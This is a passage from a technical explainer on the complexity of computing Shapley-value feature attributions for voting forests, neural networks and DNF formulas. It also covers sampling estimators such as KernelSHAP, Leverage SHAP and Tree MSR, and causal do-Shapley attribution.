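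### A vote that solves a logic puzzle

In a majority-vote random forest, each tree outputs a class and the forest outputs the most common one. The hardness proof for these forests is a reduction from 3-SAT, a logic problem whose instances are lists of clauses about true/false variables. Each clause requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Deciding whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause is NP-hard.

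Given m clauses over n variables, the reduction builds a forest with one feature per variable and one extra feature. Each clause gets a tree that outputs 1 if the input satisfies the clause and the extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always output 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m trees, so the forest outputs 1 only if every clause tree does. This happens exactly when the extra feature is 1 and the variables satisfy all the clauses.

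The input to explain is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so each coalition of variables sets its members to true and the others to false. Together, the coalitions cover every possible assignment. When the extra feature joins a coalition, the output rises from 0 to 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause, and otherwise stays at 0. The extra feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley weights of the satisfying assignments, so it is positive if some assignment satisfies every clause and zero otherwise.

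For example, suppose a dinner host has two rules: invite Ann or Bob, and leave out at least one of them. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for inviting Ann and Bob, and let x₃ be the extra feature. The forest has three trees, all of which output 0 when x₃ = 0. The table shows their outputs when x₃ = 1.

| (x₁, x₂) | Shapley weight | Tree 1: x₁ or x₂ | Tree 2: not x₁ or not x₂ | Tree 3: always 0 | Majority vote | Average |
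|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1,0) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (0,1) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (1,1) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Two guest lists satisfy both rules, so the attribution of x₃ is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The forest outputs 0 for both the input and the reference, so the three attributions add up to 0, and x₁ and x₂ get −1/6 each. If the rules were instead "invite Ann" and "don't invite Ann", the forest would always output 0 and x₃ would get 0.

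A fast method for deciding whether an attribution is above zero would therefore solve 3-SAT. But the attribution can be extremely small. With 60 variables and a single satisfying assignment that makes 30 of them true, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. As with the earlier reductions, a fast rough estimate may still be possible.

### Adding and voting

The same three trees are easy to explain if the model outputs their average, as in the last column of the table. Shapley values are linear, so we can explain each tree separately and average the results. The attribution of x₃ is 2/3 in each of trees 1 and 2 and 0 in tree 3, so its attribution in the averaged model is 4/9.

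*Linear TreeShap* (2022) notes that all the tree-ensemble algorithms available at the time worked this way. The running time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of trees, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

A vote applies a cut-off to the sum, so the effect of one tree depends on what the others output. For the average, we only need to know how often each clause holds on its own, but for the vote we need to know how often all the clauses hold at once, which we can't work out by looking at each tree separately. Under the contradictory rules about Ann, exactly one of the two clause trees outputs 1 whenever x₃ = 1. The average then gives x₃ an attribution of 1/3, even though x₃ can never change the vote.

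Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) pointed out this difference in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores*. Van den Broeck and colleagues had listed random forests as tractable, but their proof requires the forest's average output to be the sum of the trees' averages. Huang and Marques-Silva show that attribution for majority-vote forests is #P-hard even when all inputs are equally likely. For a formula with m clauses, their forest has m trees that each check one clause and m − 1 trees that always output 0, with no features beyond the formula's variables. A majority votes 1 only when every clause is satisfied, so the number of satisfying assignments can be computed from the forest's average output. The result also covers weighted votes and the classes predicted by boosted trees, because both can reproduce a majority vote.

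Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that TreeSHAP implementations must be flawed for the forests people use in practice. This is true if the user wants attributions for the predicted class. But if the program explains an averaged probability, or the summed log-odds of an XGBoost classifier, its attributions can be exact for that score. The user should then read them as explaining the score, since a feature may change the score without ever affecting the class.

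### From one reference to a dataset

If baseline attribution is hard for a class of models, interventional attribution over datasets is hard for that class too. When a dataset has only one row, the interventional rule always fills in missing features from that row, just as the baseline rule does. An algorithm that computed interventional attributions quickly for every dataset would therefore also compute baseline attributions quickly.

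The problem remains hard with larger datasets. Suppose the dataset contains the reference row and 999 copies of the input being explained. Replacing the input's values with identical values changes nothing, so each copy contributes zero to every attribution. The interventional attributions are then the baseline attributions divided by 1,000, so anyone who could compute them could multiply by 1,000 to recover the baseline attributions. Hidden Markov models can represent any dataset, so the hardness extends to them.

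### Small trees and small forests

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) ask in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* whether voting ensembles become easier to explain when they have few trees or small trees. They assume independent features, so the observational and interventional rules agree.

The analysis uses parameterized complexity, which measures running time in terms of both the input size N and a parameter k, such as the number of trees. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that is a fixed power of N multiplied by some function of k, such as 2ᵏ × N. A problem is in the class XP if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for each fixed k, but the power may grow with k, as in Nᵏ. For N = 1,000 and k = 6, 2ᵏ × N is 64,000 steps and Nᵏ is 10¹⁸.

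A #W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the groups of k people in a social network who all know one another. Researchers believe no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for this counting problem.

| What is limited | Attribution for voting decision trees |
|---|---|
| Size of each tree | Still #P-hard |
| Number of trees | In XP, but #W[1]-hard |
| Number of trees and leaves per tree | Fixed-parameter tractable |

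The 3-SAT reduction helps explain why feature attribution can be hard to compute even when each tree in the ensemble is small. A clause with three conditions needs a tree with only five leaves, because the tree can check the extra feature and then the conditions one at a time. The difficulty comes from combining many such trees.

If the number of trees is small, an algorithm can try every way of choosing one leaf from each tree. It discards a choice if the paths to two of the leaves require different values for the same feature. Otherwise, the chosen leaves determine the vote, and the probability of reaching all of them is a product of feature probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the choices that win the vote gives the forest's average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, a fast method for computing averages also yields the attributions.

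With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ choices. Five trees with 50 leaves each have about 310 million, which a computer can manage. Ten trees with 100 leaves each have 10²⁰. Even if every tree has only two leaves, 100 trees have about 10³⁰.

The same idea works for interventional attribution when the features are dependent. We can attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then label each final leaf with the majority vote. This produces a single decision tree with at most mᵏ leaves, which interventional TreeSHAP can explain against a dataset. The construction doesn't help with observational attribution over datasets, which is #P-hard even for a tree with one test.

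Bassan and colleagues show that the number of trees must appear in the exponent by a reduction from a version of the counting problem about groups of acquaintances. Suppose a company wants a committee with one member from each of k departments, in which every two members have worked together. The features encode the chosen members in binary. For each pair of departments, one tree takes the codes of the two chosen members and outputs 1 if they have worked together. The reduction also adds trees that always output 0, enough that the forest accepts only when all the other trees output 1. The number of accepted inputs is then the number of valid committees. The forest has about k² trees however large the departments are, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for attribution would give one for counting committees.

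Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who need explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. For exact explanations of a vote, this advice is useful only if a few trees predict well enough, because the method is still impractical for ensembles with hundreds of trees. Averaging the trees' outputs instead of taking a vote avoids the problem for ensembles of any size.

Reducing the number of models helps less with linear classifiers, because attribution is #P-hard for even one if its weights can have many digits. With small whole-number weights, the table of running totals from the section on independent features works for one classifier, and a table of joint totals works for any fixed number of them. Attribution for large ensembles remains #P-hard even with small weights, because a linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 can check a clause. For example, "x₁ is true,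 or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" holds exactly when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 0. For neural networks, the number of models makes no fundamental difference, because a single larger network can reproduce the vote of several.

### Neural networks and weighted votes

The proof that baseline attribution is hard for neural networks uses weighted voting games. In such a game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota q. A player is a dummy if adding it to a losing coalition never makes that coalition win.

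From 1958 to 1973, the six members of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes in its Council, and a qualified majority required 12. Luxembourg, with one vote, was a dummy. Its vote could change the result only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes.

Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-hard. We can see why from number partitioning. Given numbers that add up to 2c, we give each to a player as votes, add a player with one vote, and set the quota to c + 1. The new player matters exactly when some of the others have c votes in total, which means the numbers split evenly.

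A network can imitate the game with one yes/no feature per player. The input is again all ones and the reference all zeros, so a coalition sets exactly its members' features to 1. Marzouk and colleagues use a single sigmoid unit with output

σ(K × (total votes − q + 1/2)), where K = 2 × ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The output is at least 1 − ε for a winning coalition and at most ε for a losing one. If a player is a dummy, joining a coalition changes the output by at most ε, so the player's attribution is at most ε. Otherwise, the player turns at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, which raises the output by at least 1 − 2ε.

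The Shapley weight of that coalition may be small, so ε has to be even smaller. Let 1/C be the smallest Shapley weight for the given number of players. If ε = 1/(C + 3), a single change from losing to winning pushes the attribution above ε. The published proof uses 1 − ε for the rise and sets ε = 1/(C + 1), which is slightly too large. The factor K grows only in proportion to the number of players, so the weights stay short enough for a fast reduction.

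With six players, the smallest Shapley weight is 1/60, so ε is 1/63, or about 0.016, and K is about 8.3. Luxembourg's attribution is then about 0.003, below the threshold of 0.016. If the quota were 11 instead of 12, Luxembourg would no longer be a dummy, because its vote would matter whenever the countries before it had 10 votes. Its attribution would be about 0.097.

A network with one sigmoid unit is a logistic regression, so the proof also shows that explaining a logistic regression's predicted probability is hard even with one reference input. Explaining this probability was already known to be #P-hard when the features are independent.

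A recurrent ReLU network can simulate the game exactly. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, adds a vector that depends on the symbol, and replaces any negative numbers with 0. At the end, it outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the numbers is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

The update is the same at every step, so the network must track which player's feature it is reading. The construction moves the running total one place along the list at each step and uses its position to determine how many votes to add. If the players have 4, 2 and 1 votes and the input is 1, 0, 1, the total is 4 in the second place, then 4 in the third, then 5 in the fourth. After the last step, the network compares the total with the quota. The network matches the voting game exactly, so a player's attribution is zero if the player is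 a dummy and positive otherwise.

### Does the network ever output 1?

The hardness of baseline attribution implies that interventional attribution is hard for some distributions with independent features, since features fixed at the reference's values count as independent. But such a distribution is not a realistic model of data. For recurrent ReLU networks, Marzouk and colleagues separately prove hardness for uniformly random binary sequences.

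The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives that average. If the network outputs only 0 or 1, the average is zero exactly when the output is 0 for every sequence of the given length. A fast attribution method would therefore also solve the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether the network never outputs 1.

The proof that the emptiness problem is NP-hard is a reduction from the closest string problem. In that problem, we are given several strings of equal length and a number k, and must decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most k positions. For each given string, part of the network counts the positions where the input differs from it. The count moves along a list, as the votes did. At the last step, the network subtracts k from each count and replaces negative results with 0. The result is 0 if the input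 differs from that string in at most k positions, and at least 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results and outputs 1 if the sum is at most 1/2, which happens only when the input is close enough to every given string.

For example, take the strings 000, 011 and 101, with k = 1. The string 001 differs from each in exactly one position, and no other string is close enough to all three. The network therefore outputs 1 for one of the eight possible inputs, and its average output is 1/8. Since the output for 000 is 0, the attributions for that input add up to −1/8. If we add 110 to the list, no string is close enough to all four, so the average output and all the attributions are zero. (The appendix of the paper says at one point that a solution exists if the network never outputs 1. It should say that no solution exists.)

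These proofs rule out a fast exact method for networks in general, but an analyst can still train a simpler model to imitate the network and explain that instead. Wettenstein and colleagues mention that people use tree ensembles this way because TreeSHAP can explain them efficiently. If the ensemble adds its trees' outputs, its exact interventional attributions can be computed quickly. How well they describe the original network depends on how closely the ensemble matches it, including on the hybrid inputs created by the interventional rule, which may never occur in the data.

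## Estimating attributions by sampling

The hardness results so far concern exact attributions, and many of the proofs depend on extremely small differences. Someone who wants to know whether income accounts for 16 or 17 points of a default risk doesn't need an exact answer. For interventional attribution, random sampling gives a good enough estimate for any model that is quick to run and has bounded outputs. For observational attribution, we also need to sample the missing features given the known ones, which can be as hard as any problem in the earlier sections.

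### Random orders and random rows

To estimate interventional attributions, we draw a random row from the data and a random order of the features. We start with the row's values and replace them with the input's values, one feature at a time, in that order. The change in output when we replace feature i is one sample for feature i. Feature i's attribution is the average of this change over all rows and orders, so the average of many samples approaches it.

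The tree returns 24 for the 22-year-old reference row and 40 for the loan applicant from the section on decision trees. If we change the row's values to the applicant's in the order age, income, debts, the age of 40 lowers the output to 4, the income of 25,000 raises it to 20, and the debts of 15,000 raise it to 40. The draws are then −20 for age, 16 for income and 20 for debts. If income comes before age, the draw for age is 0. Income is equally likely to come before or after age, so the average draw for age is −10, its exact attribution against this row.

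Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws we need. If m independent draws all lie in an interval of width w, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2mε² / w²).

If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, each draw is a difference between −1 and 1, so w = 2. Setting the bound equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

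m = (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ).

For an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this is 20,000 × ln 40, or about 74,000 draws. Each draw takes two runs of the model. An error of 0.1 needs about 740 draws, and an error of 0.001 needs about 7.4 million.

The number of features, the size of the dataset and the type of model don't appear in the formula. With 20 features, replacing δ with δ/20 ensures with 95 percent confidence that all 20 estimates are accurate at once, and raises the number of draws to about 134,000. One pass through an order takes 21 runs of the model and gives a draw for every feature, so the total is about 2.8 million runs.

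Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every draw is either −1 or 1. If the draws' standard deviation is only 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives the same accuracy with about 400 draws. If the outputs are unbounded, as with log-odds, the inequality gives no guarantee unless we can bound them some other way.

The method works even for voting forests and neural networks, for which exact baseline attribution is hard, but it doesn't solve the logic puzzles in the hardness proofs. In the forest with 60 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the extra feature's attribution is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Sampling would almost certainly return 0, which is well within 0.01 of the truth, but we couldn't tell from that result whether a satisfying assignment exists. We would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ draws on average to see the output change once.

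### Why percentage accuracy is harder

An estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is useful for an attribution of 0.3 but useless for one of 0.0001. We might instead want every estimate to be within 10 percent of the true value. Arenas and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that this is impossible in polynomial time for some very simple models.

A randomized approximation algorithm returns an estimate within a fraction ε of the true attribution with probability at least 3/4. For DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), no such algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, unless NP = RP. This would mean that every problem whose yes-answers are quick to check has a fast randomized algorithm, which most theorists doubt. The result holds even when all inputs are equally likely, in which case the observational and interventional rules agree.

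The proof for general DNF formulas takes a formula M, adds a new feature x, and explains "M OR x" for an input with x = 1. Learning that x = 1 raises the expected output to 1, so x gets credit for the cases in which M is false. Its attribution is 0 if M is always true and positive otherwise. An estimate within a fixed percentage of the true attribution must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so an algorithm that guarantees such estimates would also decide whether M is always true, which is coNP-hard.

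The average output of a DNF formula is much easier to estimate. Karp and colleagues showed in 1989 how to do it quickly to within any chosen percentage, even though computing it exactly is #P-hard. But an attribution is a difference between averages, and percentage accuracy doesn't carry over to differences. If M is true for 99.9999 percent of inputs, estimating its average to within 1 percent gives almost no information about how often M is false.

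Arenas and colleagues extend the result to DNF formulas in which no feature is negated and each AND contains at most two features. Such a formula is false when all features are 0, so it cannot be always true, and the proof needs a different source of difficulty. Suppose each feature records whether one person in a group is invited to a party, and M is an OR of conditions of the form "a and b are both invited", one for each pair of strangers. M is false exactly when all the guests know each other. The attribution of x in "M OR x" is a weighted count of the guest lists that make M false.

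It is NP-hard to distinguish a group in which some m people all know one another from a group in which no more than m/3 people all know one another. The proof replaces each person with many copies who know one another, so that the attribution differs greatly between the two cases. With ten people, 100 copies of each and m = 6, the attribution is above 10⁻¹²⁴ if the largest set of mutual acquaintances has six people and below 10⁻¹⁷⁷ if it has two. Even an estimate with a relative error of 99 percent would distinguish these cases. An estimate with a small additive error need not, because 0 is correct to more than 100 decimal places in both.

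The result also holds for DNF formulas in which every feature is negated, and for the corresponding CNF formulas (ANDs of ORs), again with at most two features in each inner group.

Ranking features can be hard too. Arenas and colleagues show that no fast randomized algorithm can decide which of two features has the larger attribution unless NP = RP, even for DNF formulas without negation and with at most three features in each AND. Their proof compares an unknown attribution with a series of known ones. A fast comparison method would therefore give a fast estimate to within some percentage of the true value, which they have already ruled out. In practice, sampling can still rank features whose attributions are far enough apart. If every estimate is within 0.01 of its true value, two estimates that differ by more than 0.02 are in the right order.

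### Sampling from conditional distributions

For observational attribution, we again draw a random order and let S be the set of features before i. We then draw one row from the distribution given the features in S, draw another given S and i, and subtract the model's output for the first from its output for the second. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the earlier calculation still gives 74,000 draws for an error of 0.01, but we also need a way to draw rows from these conditional distributions.

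Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample the unknown features given the known ones. It draws complete rows and discards those that don't match x on the known features. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of known features grows. If they are 20 independent fair bits, only about one row in a million (2²⁰) matches on average, so we would need to draw about 77 billion rows to keep 74,000. With 40 such features, half of the coalitions in the random orders contain at least 20 of them.

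We can sample the missing features without rejection when the distribution has a convenient structure. If the features are independent, we can draw the missing ones directly. For naive Bayes data, we can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class given the known features, draw a class, and then draw the missing features independently. For a hidden Markov model, we can draw the hidden states given the known symbols and then fill in the missing symbols. For a dataset, we can scan for rows that match the known features and pick one at random. In all these cases, estimates with additive error take polynomial time, even though exact observational attribution is NP-hard or #P-hard when these kinds of data have dependent features.

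The flu example shows how easy the naive Bayes case can be. Bayes' rule gives v(S) exactly, so we only need to draw orders. By the normal approximation, about 1,700 random orders are enough to estimate flu's attribution of 0.204 to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. (With only three features, it is of course quicker to go through all six orders.)

The NP-hardness proof for this model uses much smaller differences, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example with 30 numbers. By Hoeffding's formula, reducing the error to 10⁻¹⁰ takes more than 10²⁰ draws, while an exact calculation would go through only about a billion coalitions.

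Some conditional distributions are hard even to approximate. Suppose a host has 60 possible guests and a list of rules, each with up to three conditions, like the clauses in the 3-SAT reduction. A program flips a fair coin and draws a random guest list. If the coin lands heads, the program reports a match when the list satisfies every rule, and if it lands tails, only when the list is empty. The data include the coin flip and whether there was a match, but not the guest list.

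If N guest lists satisfy the rules, the probability of a match is N/2⁶⁰ after heads and 1/2⁶⁰ after tails. Given a match, the probability of heads is therefore N/(N + 1), which is 0 if no list satisfies the rules and at least 1/2 otherwise.

Now let the model return 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and explain the input "tails, match". If the match comes first, it changes the expected output from 1/2 to N/(N + 1). If it comes second, the coin is already known and it changes nothing. Its observational attribution is

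1/2 × ( N/(N + 1) − 1/2 ),

which is −0.25 if no list works and at least 0 if one does. An estimate within 0.1 would show which, so even a rough estimate is NP-hard to compute.

This example has only two features and four coalitions, so all the difficulty comes from one conditional probability. The program can produce new rows quickly, but if few lists work, almost none of the rows contain a match. The interventional attribution of the match is exactly 0 because the model's output doesn't depend on it.

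### Learned substitutes

For real data, the conditional distributions are unknown, so analysts have to estimate them. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares two general approaches. Monte Carlo methods sample the missing features from an estimated conditional distribution and average the model's outputs over the samples. Regression methods predict the average output directly from the known features, which works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, v(S).

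| Method | How it estimates v(S) |
|---|---|
| Similar rows | Averages over training rows, giving more weight to those closer to x on the known features |
| Gaussian | Fits a multivariate normal distribution, whose conditional distributions have a formula |
| Gaussian copula | Rescales each feature to a normal shape, then uses the Gaussian formula for the dependence |
| Conditional trees | Groups training rows by their known features and draws the missing ones from the group that x falls in |
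| Generative network | Trains a neural network to fill in missing features, with different features hidden in each training example |
| Separate regressions | Trains one model for each coalition to predict the output |
| Surrogate regression | Trains one model for all coalitions, with a marker in place of each missing value |

Suppose income and debts have a correlation of 0.8, and a person's income is two standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian method draws debts from a normal distribution centred 1.6 standard deviations above the mean debt, with a spread of 0.6 standard deviations. The interventional rule ignores the income and draws debts from a distribution centred on the mean debt, with a spread of one standard deviation.

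If the method gives weight only to very similar rows, it has few rows to average when many features are known. If it also gives weight to less similar rows, it captures less of the dependence between features. In the limit, where all rows have equal weight, it gives interventional values.

Olsen and colleagues find that methods that assume a particular family of distributions, such as the Gaussian method, are generally the most accurate when the assumption is nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. The similarity helps because v(S) can have the same form as the model. For example, if the model is linear and the data are normally distributed, v(S) is a linear function of the known values.

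Regression methods tend to take a long time to train but explain each prediction quickly, while Monte Carlo methods do the opposite. Training a separate regression for each coalition also requires a number of models that grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features require 1,022 models, excluding the empty and full coalitions, and 20 require more than a million.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for errors in the learned distribution. If every estimated v(S) is within η of its true value, each attribution is within 2η of its true value, because it is a weighted average of differences between two such values. With η = 0.05, an attribution could be off by as much as 0.1 however many draws we take. An analyst can measure this error directly only on simulated data, where the true conditional distributions are known.

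### KernelSHAP as a regression

Estimating v(S) and choosing which coalitions to evaluate are separate problems, a distinction that Chen and colleagues use to organise 24 attribution algorithms. Random orders are one way to choose coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead fits a linear regression. Each coalition is a data point, the predictors show which features it contains, and the target is v(S) − v(∅). The fit minimises

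Σ_S w(|S|) × ( Σ_{i ∈ S} φ_i − (v(S) − v(∅)) )²

over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, with the requirement that the φ_i add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are

w(s) = 1 / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With these weights, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, as Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988.

We can check this on the forest of three voting trees from the previous section. With an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, v(S) is 1 for the coalitions {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, and 0 for all others. The attributions must add up to 0, and x₁ and x₂ play the same role, so if each of them has attribution a, x₃ has −2a. With three features, all the weights are equal, and the sum of squared errors is 10a² + 2(a + 1)². This is smallest at a = −1/6, so the attributions are −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, as before. The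 coefficients are exact even though the linear model fits badly, predicting 1/6 instead of 1 for {x₁, x₃}.

KernelSHAP fits its regression to a random sample of coalitions, because using all 2ⁿ − 2 would save no computation over the exact formula. Each evaluation of v(S) then helps to estimate all n attributions, whereas each change in output measured by adding features in a random order helps to estimate only one.

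The SHAP library's version also samples coalitions in pairs, evaluating each coalition S along with N∖S, the coalition of all the other features. This reduces noise because the Shapley formula gives v(S) and v(N∖S) weights of equal size and opposite sign, so anything that raises both values equally cancels out.

### Choosing coalitions by leverage

KernelSHAP picks each coalition with probability proportional to its regression weight, which is reasonable but not the best choice. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) uses leverage scores instead. A data point's leverage measures how much it can influence the fitted line, and points that few others resemble have high leverage. Computing leverage scores normally requires going through every data point, but Musco and Witter show that here the score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(n,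 s).

To sample by leverage, we choose a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then choose a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP instead draws very small and very large sizes more often. With 20 features, it draws coalitions of size 1 about five times as often as coalitions of size 10.

The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the squared errors of all n attributions add up to at most

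ε × γ × (φ₁² + … + φₙ²),

and the number of evaluations of v grows in proportion to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). The number γ measures how far v is from linear. It divides the squared error of the best linear fit by the squared size of the fitted values, after subtracting an equal share of the total from each attribution.

This guarantee is compatible with the result of Arenas and colleagues, which rules out percentage accuracy, because γ can be very large. It is 5 in the forest of three trees and about 2 × 10¹⁷ in the forest with 60 variables, where the guarantee gives no useful bound on percentage error. Musco and Witter note that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard.

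The errors are small for ordinary models. Musco and Witter trained boosted trees on eight datasets, computed exact baseline attributions with a tree algorithm, and compared the estimators using 10n evaluations. They measured error as the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared attributions. On Adult, a census dataset, the average was 0.0596 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.0104 for the library's version and 0.0042 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these values give errors of about 24, 10 and 6 percent of the overall size of the attributions. Across the datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the library's version. Sampling in pairs had a larger effect, reducing Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

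KernelSHAP now has guarantees too. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates the error into a main term and a remainder. If v is bounded, on the order of n log⁴ n evaluations are enough to control the remainder for KernelSHAP, and on the order of n log² n are enough for Leverage SHAP. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations than Leverage SHAP.

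### Correcting a simpler model

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the most effective estimators as methods that fit a simple model to v and return that model's exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit a linear model. A more flexible model may fit better, but its Shapley values must be easy to compute. PolySHAP, for example, fits a polynomial, which can include products of features.

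Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use decision trees as the simple model. Their method, Tree MSR, works in three steps:

- Evaluate v on a random sample of coalitions and fit boosted trees g to the results.
- Compute the exact Shapley values of g, which is fast for trees.
- Estimate the Shapley values of the difference v − g by sampling, and add them to those of g.

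Because Shapley values are linear, the result approaches the true attributions even if g fits badly. A good fit reduces the noise, because sampling only has to estimate the difference between v and g. If v is typically around 0.5 and g is off by 0.02, the noise falls by a factor of 25, and the last step needs only 1/625 as many samples for the same accuracy.

Fitting g and correcting it on the same coalitions would bias the estimate, because trees fit their training points too closely, which makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the coalitions into ten parts, fit g on nine, correct it on the tenth, and repeat for each part. Skipping the division makes the tree version 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but the error is typically 1.8 times as large.

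With 40n evaluations, the average errors over eight datasets were as follows:

| Estimator | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| The new method with a linear model (Linear MSR) | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| The new method with trees (Tree MSR) | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Some of these tests favour trees. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained a random forest because they needed a model with known exact attributions. Under the baseline rule, v is then a sum of trees, which boosted trees are well suited to approximate. But Tree MSR also did well on smaller datasets, where Witter and colleagues explained a neural network and evaluated every coalition to get the exact values. On Adult, its error was about 30 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.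 With very few evaluations, there is too little data to fit the trees well, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

The new method's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. The guarantee requires at least k²n/(εδ) evaluations, where k is the number of parts and ε multiplies a measure of how badly g fits. With ten parts and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 2,000n/ε, so the theory guarantees very little for the 40n evaluations used in the experiments.

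With random orders, the spread of the draws shows how accurate the average is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single run of KernelSHAP or Tree MSR gives no such indication, so users have to repeat the run to see how much the estimates vary. The paper presents VeriSHAP, an alternative for neural networks that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each interventional attribution. In tests on three datasets, repeating KernelSHAP 100 times with the largest samples that fitted in memory took between 123 and 351 seconds. Neither KernelSHAP nor Tree MSR could match VeriSHAP's accuracy within the same memory, although a single run of either was much faster.

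## Interventions in a causal graph

The interventional attributions in the earlier sections overwrite some of the model's inputs without changing the others. In the world, changing one feature often changes others. If a patient loses weight, for example, their blood pressure may fall too. Causal attribution accounts for these effects by using v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The do operator sets the features in S to their values in x, and the other features they influence change in response.

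Janzing and colleagues use the same notation to justify the interventional rule, but they separate each real feature from its copy in the program's input. The real features may influence one another, while the copies influence only the output. Setting some of the copies therefore doesn't change the joint distribution of the rest, so the expected output is E[f(x_S; Z_rest)] regardless of how the real features are related. Causal attribution intervenes on the real features instead.

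Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, call the resulting attributions do-Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues, whom they credit, proposed the same formula in 2020 as "causal Shapley values" for models that can be run on any input. Jung and colleagues extend it to outcomes that no available model produces, such as whether a streaming service's customers stay.

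### Rain and a wet road

Suppose a model has two input features, rain (X₁) and a wet road (X₂), and rain causes wet roads. It rains on half of all days, and the road is wet on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. The model uses only X₂ and outputs 1, a warning, when the road is wet. The input to explain is (1,1), a rainy day with a wet road.

| Known features S | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) | Causal v(S) |
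|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rain only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| wet road only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of rain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attribution of wet road | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The causal rule gives rain some credit because actual rain wets the road, even though the model never uses the rain input. The interventional rule gives it none, because typing "rain" into the app doesn't wet the road.

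The causal and observational rules give the same attributions here, but different ones if the model uses the cause. Suppose the model outputs 1 when it rains. Seeing a wet road raises the probability of rain to 0.9, but hosing the road down doesn't make rain more likely. The observational rule attributes 0.3 to rain and 0.2 to the wet road, while the causal and interventional rules both attribute 0.5 to rain and 0 to the wet road.

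If the model reads both features, all three rules can differ. For a model that predicts a delay of x₁ + 2x₂ minutes, the attributions of rain and the wet road are:

- 0.5 and 1 under the interventional rule
- 0.7 and 0.8 under the observational rule
- 0.9 and 0.6 under the causal rule

### When the rules agree

If no hidden variable influences two or more of the features, Jung and colleagues' formula for the causal value function becomes

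E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ_z f(x_S, z) × Π_{i ∉ S} P(z_i | the features before i).

The features are in causal order, z runs over all values of the features outside S, and each probability uses the values in x for the features in S. To sample an input from this distribution, we go through the features in order, keep those in S fixed, and draw each of the others given the ones before it.

The observational weights also contain a factor for each feature in S, and they are divided by P(x_S). If S contains every cause of its members, these extra factors multiply to P(x_S) and cancel, so the causal and observational values of S are equal. In the example, {wet road} is the only coalition that lacks a cause of one of its members, but its two values are still equal if the model uses only the wet road feature. The two rules also give equal values for a longer chain of causes if the model uses only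 the last feature.

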